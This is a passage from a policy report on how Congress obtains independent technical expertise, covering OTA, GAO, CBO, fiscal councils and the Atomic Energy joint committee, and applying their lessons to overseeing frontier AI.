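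Ashton Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) examined lasers and particle beams. Carter, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former OTA employee, wrote it under contract. According to Warner, he and the OTA manager in charge, Peter Sharfman, held higher security clearances than any member's personal aides. Carter spent three days at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, where staff briefed him on an X-ray laser. He concluded that such weapons were very unlikely to provide a successful defence, and that neither the public nor national policymakers should count on one.

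The Pentagon formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper, alleging numerous errors. OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the criticisms to three outside experts, who told him not to withdraw it. Warner calls all three unsympathetic to missile defence, but gives evidence for only one, the physicist Charles Townes.

His complaints about procedure are stronger. The study had no advisory panel. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without the board's approval, and as a background paper it could also be published without that approval. Politicians and commentators still took it as OTA's official verdict. Carter and Sharfman had shown a draft to an Army office, which warned them that it contained sensitive material controlled by the Department of Energy and the Pentagon's missile-defence office. By Warner's account, they did not seek clearance from either.

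Several senators wanted the FBI to investigate. The FBI said it needed a request from OTA's board or from an agency involved. Warner reports that the Pentagon was reluctant to make one because it would have had to publicly identify which passages were sensitive. OTA and the Pentagon began drafting a standard clearance procedure instead.

OTA's board had ordered a full assessment in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out. OTA published it in 1985. Its findings were more balanced and more equivocal than Carter's, though Keiper notes that it still offered little hope to the programme's supporters. The Los Angeles Times article *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’* quoted Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, warning that the country could spend billions and buy greater instability. A Pentagon spokesman rejected Aspin's conclusion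 and said he had not seen the report.

Congress then passed legislation in December 1985 ordering a comprehensive classified study, along with an unclassified version. The study was to examine whether the system could work, whether it could survive an attack, and whether anyone could write the necessary software. The unclassified version was the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988).

The study's 18-member panel included managers from the defence companies Hughes and McDonnell Douglas, staff of weapons laboratories and university scientists. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office running the programme, supplied comments and information, and its chief scientist attended as an invited observer. OTA chose not to seek the intelligence agencies' official judgments on how the Soviet Union might respond, so that nobody would mistake its conclusions for an intelligence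 estimate. It consulted other experts on Soviet military research instead.

Its main findings were unfavourable:

- On optimistic assumptions, the United States might deploy an early system between 1995 and 2000. Depending on Soviet countermeasures, it might destroy anything from a few attacking warheads to "a modest fraction" of them.
- Soviet nuclear anti-satellite weapons threatened to degrade the early systems severely, although the Pentagon's programme office thought it could meet the threat.
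- Nobody could test the software realistically. Shuger, in *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People*, quotes OTA's warning of a significant probability of "a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used the system in a real war.
- The programme office and its contractors had done no serious study of what would happen if both countries had comparable defences in space, where each might gain by striking the other's first.

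The last finding shows one benefit of access. OTA found a gap in the executive branch's own analysis, which Congress could hardly have learned about from officials' summaries of the work they had done.

OTA delivered the classified version, about 900 pages long, at the end of August 1987, some 20 months after Congress had ordered it. The public version did not appear until May 1988. In its preface, OTA complained that the Pentagon's bureaucracy had moved very slowly or not at all until the programme office intervened in late November. Staff from OTA and the programme office revised the entire report until both thought it safe to publish, but the Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system and how its satellites might survive. OTA printed those chapters' tables of contents and summarised their conclusions in its opening chapter.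 It argued that adversaries would have learned nothing new from the missing analysis, and that withholding it stifled debate in the United States.

Legislators with access to the classified report therefore had the full argument more than eight months before most of it became public. Voters and outside scientists could read the conclusions of the missing chapters but could not check the reasoning. According to Keiper, the report still gave Democrats in Congress arguments for scaling back the programme, though many already had doubts about its cost and its effect on arms control.

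Later events were broadly consistent with OTA's caution. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) found that the programme had allocated $4.9 billion to lasers and particle beams between 1985 and 1993, and that these technologies had advanced more slowly than expected. This fits Carter's doubts but does not settle whether he was right, because GAO assessed the programme's progress and not whether such a defence could ever work.

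OTA reduced the executive's information advantage on missile defence with the help of cleared staff, a statutory duty on agencies to answer, and a programme office that eventually cooperated. A congressional body studying the classified AI tests under Executive Order 14409 would need at least the same. It would also find evidence harder to obtain than OTA did, because private companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models, whereas missile defence was a government programme.

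### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. They then ended OTA's funding, and the office closed at the end of September 1995.

Saving money can explain only part of the decision to close OTA. The agency accounted for about 1% of the congressional budget, so closing it made little difference to spending, but the closure let the new majority show that it would sacrifice a whole agency.

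Critics of OTA relied heavily on the claim that it duplicated work done elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The work done after OTA closed counts against that claim. GAO, one of the bodies critics had named as able to take over, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, while OTA in its mature years had published 20 to 30 reports annually. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, took on more studies for Congress, but they work mainly for executive agencies and usually seek expert consensus, while OTA laid out competing options.

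Partisan hostility contributed to OTA's closure. In 1984 Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on OTA's board, warned that its work on missile defence, a partisan subject, might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the agency. Keiper reports that many leading Republicans still resented the missile-defence studies in 1995 and thought OTA too liberal, although few admitted it publicly. Other Republicans supported the agency. Senator Charles Grassley, who sat on the board, praised its analyses as credible, and Representative Amo Houghton tried to save it by moving it into the Library of Congress.

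Bimber (1998) explains in *The Death of an Agency* that Republicans picked OTA over other targets because it had a tiny budget, little political visibility and no constituency to defend it. OTA dealt mainly with committee chairmen, and the large class of new members hardly knew it existed. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites Bimber's observation that OTA had a less formal place in policymaking than its sister agencies. Congress kept the Congressional Budget Office, a sister agency whose estimates it used in its budget process.

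Bimber's explanation fits the evidence best. Some Republicans were hostile to the OTA and wanted to close it, and they could do so with little political risk because few members would notice the loss. Even very accurate reports on AI would not protect a new body from closure if only a handful of committee leaders used them.

### Too slow for Congress?

Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee after the 1994 election, said that OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Its reports took too long for Congress, which often has to act with little warning. Former staff replied that OTA worked on long-term problems, which one of them compared to termites in the basement rather than a wolf at the door.

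Frontier AI makes Walker's objection harder to answer. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days. An 18-month assessment begun the day they took effect would have appeared more than 17 months after they ended.

Technology assessment can be much faster than that. The German parliament's equivalent of OTA released a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. OTA also provided briefings and preliminary findings during long studies.

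Working faster can mean skipping safeguards, however. Carter finished his 1984 paper within about a year of Reagan's speech, and Warner attacked it for lacking a balanced panel, review by the board and formal security clearance, the safeguards that made full assessments slow. To report on a development decision within days, an institution would need cleared staff, agreed methods and access to documents before the decision came, because it could not recruit a panel in a week.

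Long studies can still help Congress write laws about AI, because some questions will outlast any particular model, such as how far to trust a developer's own safety tests or what an incident report should contain. On missile defence, 20 months was soon enough because Congress was still being asked to fund the programme. But a long study would come too late for a member who wants to know why a company stopped training last week.

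### GAO's technology office

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office (STAA) in 2019, at the direction of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reported plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Transformer reported that it had more than 100 staff by 2026.

*Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes a September 2025 GAO statement that the agency had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019. GAO had also begun an annual series on emerging trends and was publishing short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents. Its staff advised members and their aides on the implications of AI. This work addresses the complaint about speed, though a legislator can learn from two pages what an agent is but not much about how a particular company supervises one.

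GAO's technology assessment office has no bipartisan board like OTA's. It answers to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. In a 2019 report quoted by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, the National Academy of Public Administration found that the office's staff worked on performance audits as well as technology assessments. Some interviewees feared that audits would take priority over assessments.

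A dispute over GAO can also hurt its technology assessment work. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a spending bill that would cut GAO's budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, warned that the cuts would force him to reduce investment in science and technology, along with much else.

### What GAO can demand

On paper, GAO has more power to obtain information from federal agencies than OTA had. Section 716 of title 31 of the US Code requires every agency to give the Comptroller General information about its duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can make a written request, wait 20 days for a response, report the refusal to Congress and then sue.

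The exceptions to GAO's power to sue for records matter for AI. The Comptroller General cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the White House budget director can also block a suit over certain internal deliberations and law-enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. Even a permitted suit may fail. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General lacked standing. In 2017 Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue.

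With these powers, GAO could probably demand CAISI's test results on unreleased American models, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. GAO would have to protect the results as the department does, but it could brief members of Congress in confidence. It would have more trouble getting the results of the NSA's classified tests, which the president might place under the intelligence exception.

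GAO has far less power over AI developers than OTA, whose board could have subpoenaed them. GAO can subpoena a private company's records only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them. Many federal contracts give GAO access to records that directly concern the contract, so it might examine a developer's dealings with a military customer. But it has no general right to see the training logs of an unreleased model or the reasons for a pause. GAO's chatbot tests in 2026 did not require such a right because the investigators used popular products already on sale or free to use.

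### The Tech FUTURES Act draft

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would legally require the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to keep its technology office, STAA, running. A new Comptroller General could then no longer close the office or merge it into another. The commission, an advisory body that Congress created, released the draft in July.

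The clause on independence directs the Comptroller General to grant the staff "complete research independence" and as much administrative independence as practicable. Its wording closely follows the law governing the Congressional Research Service. The clause would help an STAA analyst whose superiors at GAO disliked a finding. Another clause bars partisan bias in the office's work. Neither clause could stop Congress from cutting the office's funding, which is how OTA ended.

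Any member of Congress, not only a committee chairman, could request work. At the start of each Congress, the office would tell every member and committee which technologies it might analyse. Hundreds of members could then come to rely on the office, which directly addresses the weakness Bimber identified. However, a small staff could receive more requests than it could handle. The director could organise the requests, but the draft sets no order of priority.

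Under the clause, members could ask STAA to check any technology assessment or recommendation that the president or an agency sent to Congress, estimate the likely results and examine alternatives. The clause would have suited the missile-defence dispute well if it had applied in 1983. It would do less about the government's tests of frontier models, because it covers only documents that Congress has received, and Executive Order 14409 does not require agencies to send Congress the test results.

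The draft also requires horizon scanning, or looking for important trends in science and technology before they become urgent. GAO already does this, but a legal duty would make it harder to drop. The director could begin other studies without a request, within GAO's rules. For example, a director who noticed that companies were using far more capable models internally than they were selling could start a study before any member of Congress knew to ask for one.

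The draft would allow STAA to give members classified as well as unclassified briefings, but does not specify how STAA would obtain classified information. It also leaves publication largely to GAO, with no deadline for an unclassified version like the one Congress sought for the missile-defence study.

The authorised funding is $13.4 million a year, with no adjustment for inflation. OTA's last full budget would be worth about $45 million today, according to Transformer, or roughly $237,000 for each of its 190 employees. At that rate, $13.4 million would pay for about 57 people, barely half of STAA's present staff. GAO could add money from its general budget, and Congress could appropriate more or less than the authorised sum. A separate clause would make the office's request, prepared by its own director, a distinct item in GAO's budget, so that members could see when they were cutting the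 office's funding.

The authorisation would last ten years, and a year before it expired the Comptroller General and the office's director would each report on whether the office was effective and still necessary. A fixed review might improve on the sudden vote that ended OTA, since members would have evidence to consider, but it would also give opponents a known date to campaign against renewal. The draft's funding clause mistakenly refers to a date in subsection (h), which contains none, and apparently means the renewal date in subsection (j).

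The draft would make STAA more secure and easier for members to use, but it would not add a right of access to developers' information or strengthen GAO's powers over agencies. The office could hire AI specialists on flexible terms and appoint fellows for up to two years. Fellows could not publicly disclose commercially valuable information, which would reassure companies that chose to share information, but companies could still refuse.

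### Reviving OTA

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive OTA by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. The Center for Study of Responsive Law lists attempts to restore the funding in ten Congresses since OTA closed. In the closest recent attempt, the House approved $6 million for fiscal year 2020, but the final law left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount.

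At OTA's old cost per employee, $6 million would pay for about 25 people. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent of the old agency would now cost closer to $100 million. The request is best understood as money to reopen the office, and Congress would have to add more later.

Supporters have also tried to update the agency through the OTA Improvement and Enhancement Act, which would rename it the Congressional Office of Technology and revise its duties and working methods. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in 2019 with 51 co-sponsors, one of them a Republican. In the 2023–24 Congress, the House version had 11 co-sponsors, all Democrats, though Republican Senator Thom Tillis backed a companion bill.

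Supporters of reviving OTA now also cite AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls for Congress to rebuild the agency so that lawmakers have a source of information other than the industry. The Democratic majorities due in 2027 may make a revival more likely, but an agency that only one party wanted could be at risk when control next changes.

Choosing between OTA and GAO may be a mistake. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a Harvard Ash Center policy paper by Graves and Daniel Schuman, compares three approaches. Congress could give the GAO office more resources and autonomy, revive OTA with new procedures and legal authority, or do both and let each body specialise. The paper favours doing both. The Tech FUTURES draft is a modest version of the GAO approach that would increase the office's autonomy more than its funding.

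The case for reviving OTA while keeping GAO's technology assessment work rests partly on their different legal powers over information about frontier AI. GAO can go to court to obtain agency records, while OTA's board could subpoena company documents if seven of its members agreed. GAO could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for its test results on a model, and a revived OTA could compare them with the developer's own results. The two bodies would need rules for sharing confidential material, and Congress would have to pay for two staffs in a field where experts are scarce and expensive.

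OTA's subpoena power would probably be challenged the first time anyone used it. A developer could argue that its documents had too little to do with a legitimate legislative purpose, or could delay, and the 1972 Act doesn't say how the board would enforce its demand. Board members would also have to agree across party lines to confront a powerful company, which they apparently never did in two decades. Still, a developer that knew the board could subpoena its documents might hand over more voluntarily. The Tech FUTURES draft wouldn't give developers that reason to cooperate.

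## The Congressional Budget Office and the end of a presidential monopoly on budget figures

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills and projects the federal budget for the US Congress. Congress created CBO in 1974 and kept it when it closed OTA in 1995. CBO cannot block a bill or alter the president's budget, and it has no power comparable to the OTA board's subpoena power. Even so, when a president asks for an expensive law, Congress can compare his figures with estimates from people he did not appoint.

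### What Congress lacked before 1974

From 1921 the president sent Congress a yearly budget for the whole government, prepared by his own budget specialists. Congress divided the work among separate committees, and none was responsible for how total spending compared with revenue. The Joint Committee on Taxation had tax experts on its staff, but Congress had no comparable office for spending and the economy. A member who doubted the president's forecast, or the estimated cost of a new programme, usually had to ask the officials who had produced the figure.

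In the early 1970s President Nixon also refused to spend large sums that Congress had approved. Congress responded by passing the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which became law on 12 July 1974. The Act restricted the president's ability to withhold money, gave each chamber a budget committee and set up CBO to serve them.

### Mandate, director and access to data

The United States Code's *Congressional Budget Office* (2024) ranks CBO's duties to Congress. Its primary duty is to the two budget committees. The committees that handle appropriations and taxes come next, and other committees get additional help where practicable. Any member can get information that CBO has already compiled. The law also sets deadlines, such as 15 February each year for the director's report to the budget committees on revenue, spending and alternative budget choices.

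The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate hear from the budget committees and then appoint the director "without regard to political affiliation". The term is four years and ends on 3 January of the year before a presidential election. According to Budget Counsel's *CBA, as Enacted (Contents)*, an earlier version of the Act would have set a six-year term and required both chambers to approve the choice. The president has no role in appointment or removal. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, so a majority in one chamber could dismiss a director whose estimates it disliked. The current term ends on 3 January 2027, the day the new Congress begins, and the next appointment will show whether the incoming leaders disregard political affiliation as the Act requires.

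Executive departments and regulatory agencies must give CBO any available material that its director considers necessary. Until 2024, they could refuse if disclosure would break the law, and many laws protect tax, health and business records. The Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act removed that exception. CBO must now protect the material as strictly as the agency that supplied it does, and a later law can narrow CBO's access only by referring specifically to the access provision. That provision sets no penalty for an agency that refuses, and it gives CBO no right to demand records from private companies.

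### The baseline and the cost estimate

CBO's baseline projects revenue, spending and the deficit over ten years, assuming that current laws generally stay as they are and that the changes they already schedule take effect. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) gives the example of the deduction for state and local taxes, which was capped at $40,000 in 2025 but will be capped at $10,000 after 2029. CBO has to assume the cap will fall, even if most members of Congress expect a later Congress to prevent it. Each edition also has cut-off dates. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* for 2025 to 2035 covered laws enacted by 6 January 2025 and economic news up to 4 December 2024.

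A baseline can therefore differ from the actual result even if CBO made no mistake. CBO's January 2025 projection of revenue for fiscal year 2025 was $203 billion too low (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). Customs duties accounted for $114 billion of that, because President Trump raised tariffs after CBO had finished its projection. Excluding customs duties, the error was about 2%. CBO published these errors alongside its average past errors, which were 6% for revenue and 3% for spending in projections of the coming fiscal year.

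A cost estimate measures a bill against the baseline. If the baseline shows a programme costing $50 billion next year and a bill would raise the cost to $56 billion, the estimate for that year is $6 billion. The 1974 Act also requires CBO, where practicable, to prepare an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, apart from appropriations bills. For most tax bills, CBO must use figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation.

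These estimates matter because Congress can set itself limits on spending and revenue. A member who thinks a bill breaks them can raise a point of order, a formal objection that stops the bill unless the chamber waives the limit. In the Senate, a waiver often takes 60 of the 100 votes. Congress therefore needs an estimate before it votes. A committee could ignore an OTA report, but nearly every member with a bill needs to know its cost, which gave CBO the broad base of users that OTA lacked.

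Repetition also lets legislators compare this year's baseline with last year's and ask what changed. They can learn how far to trust the figures, which is hard to do from a single report. Sponsors may even change a bill before its estimate is published, because they know one is coming.

The same rules encourage legislators to write bills in ways that lower their estimated cost. A tax cut that expires after four years has a lower estimated ten-year cost than a permanent one, even if its sponsors intend to renew it. Congress can also use a different estimate from CBO's, because the law lets the budget committees determine which estimates count for points of order. In 2025 Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, which made extending them look almost free. The majority prevailed on procedure, but CBO still published the cost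 under current law, and that figure remained part of the debate.

### Two estimates of the Clinton health plan

In 1993 President Clinton proposed to guarantee health insurance to everyone in the United States. Employers would pay part of their workers' premiums, and most people under 65 would get insurance through regional purchasing bodies called health alliances. Federal subsidies would limit an employer's costs to 7.9% of its payroll, or as little as 3.5% for small firms with low wages.

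The administration published its health plan in October 1993 and expected it to reduce the deficit. The Congressional Budget Office disagreed in *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal*, published in February 1994.

| | Administration | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the deficit, 1995–2000 | $59 billion lower | $74 billion higher |
| Effect in 1999 | $18 billion lower | $21 billion higher |
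| Effect in 2000 | $38 billion lower | $10 billion higher |
| Employer subsidies in 2000 | $33 billion | $58 billion |
| Effect in 2004 | no estimate | negligible |

The two estimates for 2000 were $48 billion apart, and employer subsidies made up $25 billion of the gap. CBO explained that $25 billion as follows:

- Premiums accounted for $15 billion. CBO expected the average premium to be about 15% higher than the administration did, partly because the new plans would pay for care that state and local governments were then funding at public hospitals.
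- Different data accounted for $6 billion. CBO used Census Bureau figures on employment and payroll for 5.1 million firms. The administration used a household survey and gave each worker an estimated average wage for the firm, which in CBO's view hid many of the low-wage firms that would qualify for subsidies.
- Workers' behaviour accounted for $4 billion. Because the subsidy depended on a firm's average wage, CBO expected low-paid workers to cluster in separate firms that would qualify. The administration had made no explicit allowance for this.

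A member of Congress could use this breakdown to question an official about the premium or the wage data without having to argue over the entire plan. The executive branch had helped produce the breakdown. The Census Bureau ran calculations to CBO's specifications, the government's health actuaries supplied data, and White House budget staff explained how the administration had reached its own numbers. More than 40 CBO employees contributed to the study.

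CBO called the difference between the two totals small compared with the uncertainty in the projections. Using the administration's premiums in its own model, CBO found that the plan would reduce the 2000 deficit by $17 billion. With premiums 10% above CBO's own assumption, the plan would increase that deficit by $36 billion. Whether the plan appeared to save money could therefore depend on a disputed guess about premiums. CBO also thought the plan might reduce the deficit in the long run, and estimated that by 2004 the country would be spending 7% less on health care than it would without the plan.

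A second finding may have hurt the administration as much as the deficit figure. CBO concluded that the alliances would act mainly as agents of the federal government, so the budget should include their money and count the compulsory premiums as government receipts. CBO estimated that $580 billion would pass through the alliances in 2000, about half of the $1,153 billion in total federal receipts for 1993. CBO said its role in this question was strictly advisory and asked Congress and the president to settle it by law.

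Politicians used the analysis immediately. On the day of its release, Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, issued a statement in *CBO Health Care Report* (Dole 1994), under a headline about a deficit and a government tax on employers. The Senate Finance Committee (1994) had already arranged to question CBO's director the next morning. In August, the Congressional Research Service (1994) was still giving members both figures for 2000, the $38 billion reduction and the $10 billion increase. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then in its last full year, published a guide to the rival calculations, *Understanding Estimates of the Impact of Health Reform on the Federal Budget* (1994).

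Congress never passed the plan, so nobody can know whose estimate was closer. The plan had powerful opponents regardless of CBO's estimate, so it would be an overstatement to say that CBO defeated it. Even without CBO, Congress would have had estimates from consulting firms. Lewin-VHI had arrived at almost the same average premium as CBO, and Hewitt Associates had told a House committee in November 1993 that premiums would be higher still. But CBO had standing with both parties, and the administration could not dismiss it as it could a consultant, because Congress used CBO's figures for every other bill.

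### Are CBO's forecasts more accurate?

The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2025) compares CBO's two-year and five-year economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the administration and two groups of private forecasters. Earlier editions found the average errors broadly similar. CBO is grading its own work, but it publishes the errors, and the result is hardly flattering. If that finding is right, the creation of CBO in 1974 gave Congress forecasts that were not much more accurate but came from people with no policy to defend. That independence should matter most when an administration has a strong reason to be optimistic.

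In 2025, for example, the president's Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of roughly 4% a year from 2025 through 2028, after new tax cuts and tariffs. The White House budget office expected about 3%. CBO forecast 2.2% for 2026 and about 1.8% a year after that, close to the forecasts of the Federal Reserve and most outside forecasters, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* also found the administration's forecasts out of line with those of CBO and private forecasters.

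Growth was then around 2.5% in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2% in 2026, which left the economy more than 2% smaller than the president's advisers had projected, according to the *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget. The Committee warns that many unrelated events affect growth, so a miss does not prove that the advisers misjudged the effects of the tax law. This is also only one episode, but a legislator who had planned on CBO's number in 2025 would have been better prepared than one who had planned on the White House's.

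### Evidence from other countries

Many countries now have a fiscal council, an independent body that checks the government's budget figures but does not set policy. Beetsma and Debrun have modelled how such a body could affect deficits. In their model, politicians who care mostly about the near future run excessive deficits, and voters cannot tell how competent their politicians are. Impartial public analysis helps voters judge that competence, which makes careless budgeting riskier for politicians.

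The main attempt to test the effect across countries is *Independent Fiscal Councils*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018). They counted 39 councils in 2016, two-thirds of which had opened after 2007. Comparable forecasts existed only for the European Union, so their statistical tests covered 27 EU countries. Beetsma and colleagues published a journal version in 2019.

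For each country and year, the study subtracted the later estimate of growth, or of the budget balance before interest payments, from the government's forecast a year earlier. A positive result meant the government had been too optimistic. The study then tested whether errors were smaller where a council had been active the year before, controlling for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all of them in the same year, and each country's debt, economic cycle and budget rules.

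| Outcome | Difference where a council existed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | 0.3 points lower | no |
| Optimism of budget forecasts | 0.7% of GDP lower | no |
| Size of growth forecast errors | 0.25 points larger | no |
| Size of budget forecast errors | 1.1% of GDP smaller | only at the 10% level |
| Compliance with spending and deficit limits | 1.1% of GDP better | only at the 10% level |

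If councils had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at the 10% level less than one time in ten. Economists usually want stronger evidence. But the estimated improvement in budget forecasts is large, about two-thirds of the average error.

Banks and international organisations publish growth forecasts, so a government whose forecasts differ greatly from theirs looks odd. But few outsiders can produce a detailed budget forecast, which may be why the councils seem to have helped with those. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that a council breaks the government's monopoly on these figures. Once they accounted for errors in budget forecasts, the separate link between councils and compliance became statistically insignificant, which suggests that much of the effect on compliance came through more realistic forecasts.

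These findings do not show that the councils caused the improvement. A government that has already decided to budget honestly may be more willing to create a council, and Beetsma and colleagues could not find a statistical method to rule this out. They also warn that a council might push governments towards creative accounting, which their data would not reveal. They could not tell which kinds of council worked best. Legal independence and a protected budget made no detectable difference, though the sample was probably too small to show one. The study therefore does not prove that any particular safeguard would work in an institution for AI.

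European officials have been willing to act on incomplete evidence. A draft EU law in December 2017 called for governments to follow their council's assessment or explain publicly why they disagreed. Some councils already worked under this "comply or explain" principle, with mixed results. Economists have since argued, including in SUERF's *The reform of the EU fiscal framework*, that the councils should have a larger role in enforcing EU budget rules.

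### When access failed in Canada

Canada created a Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006, after a scandal over government sponsorship and advertising. Any member of either house could ask the officer to estimate the cost of a proposal. With some exceptions, the law gave the officer "free and timely access" to departments' financial and economic data when the work required it.

In 2012 Thomas Mulcair, the leader of the opposition, asked Kevin Page, Canada's parliamentary budget officer, whether the government could achieve the savings in its budget, including those from cutting staff. Ministers had already claimed in the House of Commons that Page was exceeding his powers. Page replied that he would do the analysis only if the Federal Court confirmed that it was part of his job, and he asked the court whether he could request information from departments about their planned savings from staff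 cuts.

The government's lawyer and the speakers of both houses argued that the court had no right to decide the case because the budget officer was an internal matter for Parliament. The Federal Court rejected this argument in its *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* of 22 April 2013. The judge held that the law protected individual members from the will of the majority, and that a majority that wanted to limit the officer's mandate would have to change the law. But he declined to answer Page's questions because he considered the dispute hypothetical. Page had never asked a department for the data on Mulcair's behalf, so no department had refused him.

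Both sides carried on as before. Mulcair declared victory and predicted that no more litigation would be necessary (Global News, *Federal court dodges direct ruling on Page*). Page's interim successor asked the government for disclosure (Maclean's, *Enter the librarian*). The prime minister called Page's court action partisan (Maclean's, *And now the parliamentary librarian steps in*). In September, Mulcair (2013) was still arguing, in a letter to the next permanent officer, that the officer could take a refusal to court.

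The ruling came three weeks after the end of the fiscal year covered by the 2012 budget. Parliament had a clear legal right of access but did not get an answer in time to use it. A procedure like GAO's, which starts with a written request, would have avoided part of the problem, because Page would have had either the data or a refusal on record before going to court. Page's position was also weaker than a CBO director's, because he worked within the Library of Parliament under a librarian who answered to the two speakers, who opposed his case. A new institution for AI would need a fixed deadline, a remedy that works within weeks, and a head whose superiors cannot withdraw their support during a dispute.

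### An AI baseline

Government departments hold most of the data behind a budget projection and must share it with CBO. The equivalent data about frontier AI is held by developers, so a law copied from CBO's would give an AI institution access only to what developers had already told an agency.

The Clinton study suggests a way around this. CBO's best evidence came from wage and employment data that the Census Bureau had gathered from millions of private companies, and the Bureau did the calculations that CBO requested. A legislature could similarly require developers to report a few standard quantities to a statistical agency and let its own office specify the analysis. The office would learn how much computing power the largest training runs used without needing each company's trade secrets. Totals that could identify a single developer might have to stay confidential.

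The office could then publish a baseline for AI, a projection of what models will be able to do if present trends and laws continue. One possible measure is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon starts at *H* hours and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months.

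Suppose the best model has a horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 96 hours in a year, or 12 working days. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 39 hours, roughly one working week. After 18 months, the horizon would be about 272 hours at the faster rate and 71 at the slower one. A committee considering a law that takes effect in 18 months and applies only to models with a horizon above 100 hours could see that the law would cover the best model only at the faster rate.

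These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They also depend on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, which considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Both paths pass 16 hours within three months, after which the office could not reliably check its own projection. CBO can compare a revenue forecast with the money the Treasury received, but an AI office would have to keep building longer tests and say when a change in the figures came from a new test rather than a better model. It would do better to publish both paths than to average them.

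The EU study also found that governments under stricter budget rules made more optimistic forecasts, perhaps so that their plans would appear to comply. A developer could have a similar reason to report a 95-hour horizon if safety duties began at 100 hours. The office would need to check the companies' figures, for example by running a sample of the tests itself. It could also publish its methods, computer code and past errors, as CBO says it does to make its work credible (Congressional Budget Office 2026). But it would have to keep some test questions secret, or developers could train their models on the answers.

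An AI office could also write an equivalent of the cost estimate for each bill, setting out which models the bill would cover when it took effect, what developers would have to report, and how soon the legislature would see it. Getting legislators to use these products would be harder. Congress has to fund the government every year, so it cannot avoid budget figures for long, but it can go years without passing a law on frontier AI. A chamber could create an occasion for using the office's work by refusing to debate the budgets of the agencies that test AI models until it had received the latest baseline. It could also require those agencies to explain any large difference between their assessment and the office's.

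## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the proposals for a joint committee on AI

The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw American nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1946 to 1977. Unlike OTA and CBO, which employed analysts to inform legislators, the committee consisted of legislators, and the law required officials to tell them about a programme that was almost entirely secret. The committee learned a great deal this way, but it also came to promote nuclear technology, which its critics thought made it a poor overseer. Several senators, a think tank and a former government adviser have proposed a special committee or commission for AI.

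### The duty to inform

Until August 1945 only a handful of members of Congress knew that the government was building an atomic bomb, although Congress had paid for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the programme to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created the Joint Committee to oversee it. The Act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities.

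The 1946 Act required the AEC to give the joint committee information while it was still current and without being asked, whereas most committees have to know what to ask for. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other government agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy. Neither law set a penalty for officials who withheld information.

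The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in either group. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, hire its own experts and use the staff of government agencies. Unlike other permanent joint committees, it could also write bills, and both chambers sent it all legislation that dealt mainly with atomic energy.

Members needed no security clearance, though the FBI investigated their staff. In its first years the committee chose not to ask how many atomic bombs the country had, partly because members feared a leak. The fear had some basis. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member, revealed on television that American scientists were trying to build a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, while President Truman was still deciding in secret whether to go ahead. In January 1953 the physicist John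 Wheeler lost part of the committee staff's secret history of the hydrogen bomb on a train to Washington. The executive branch's record was worse, since the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

### From information to policy

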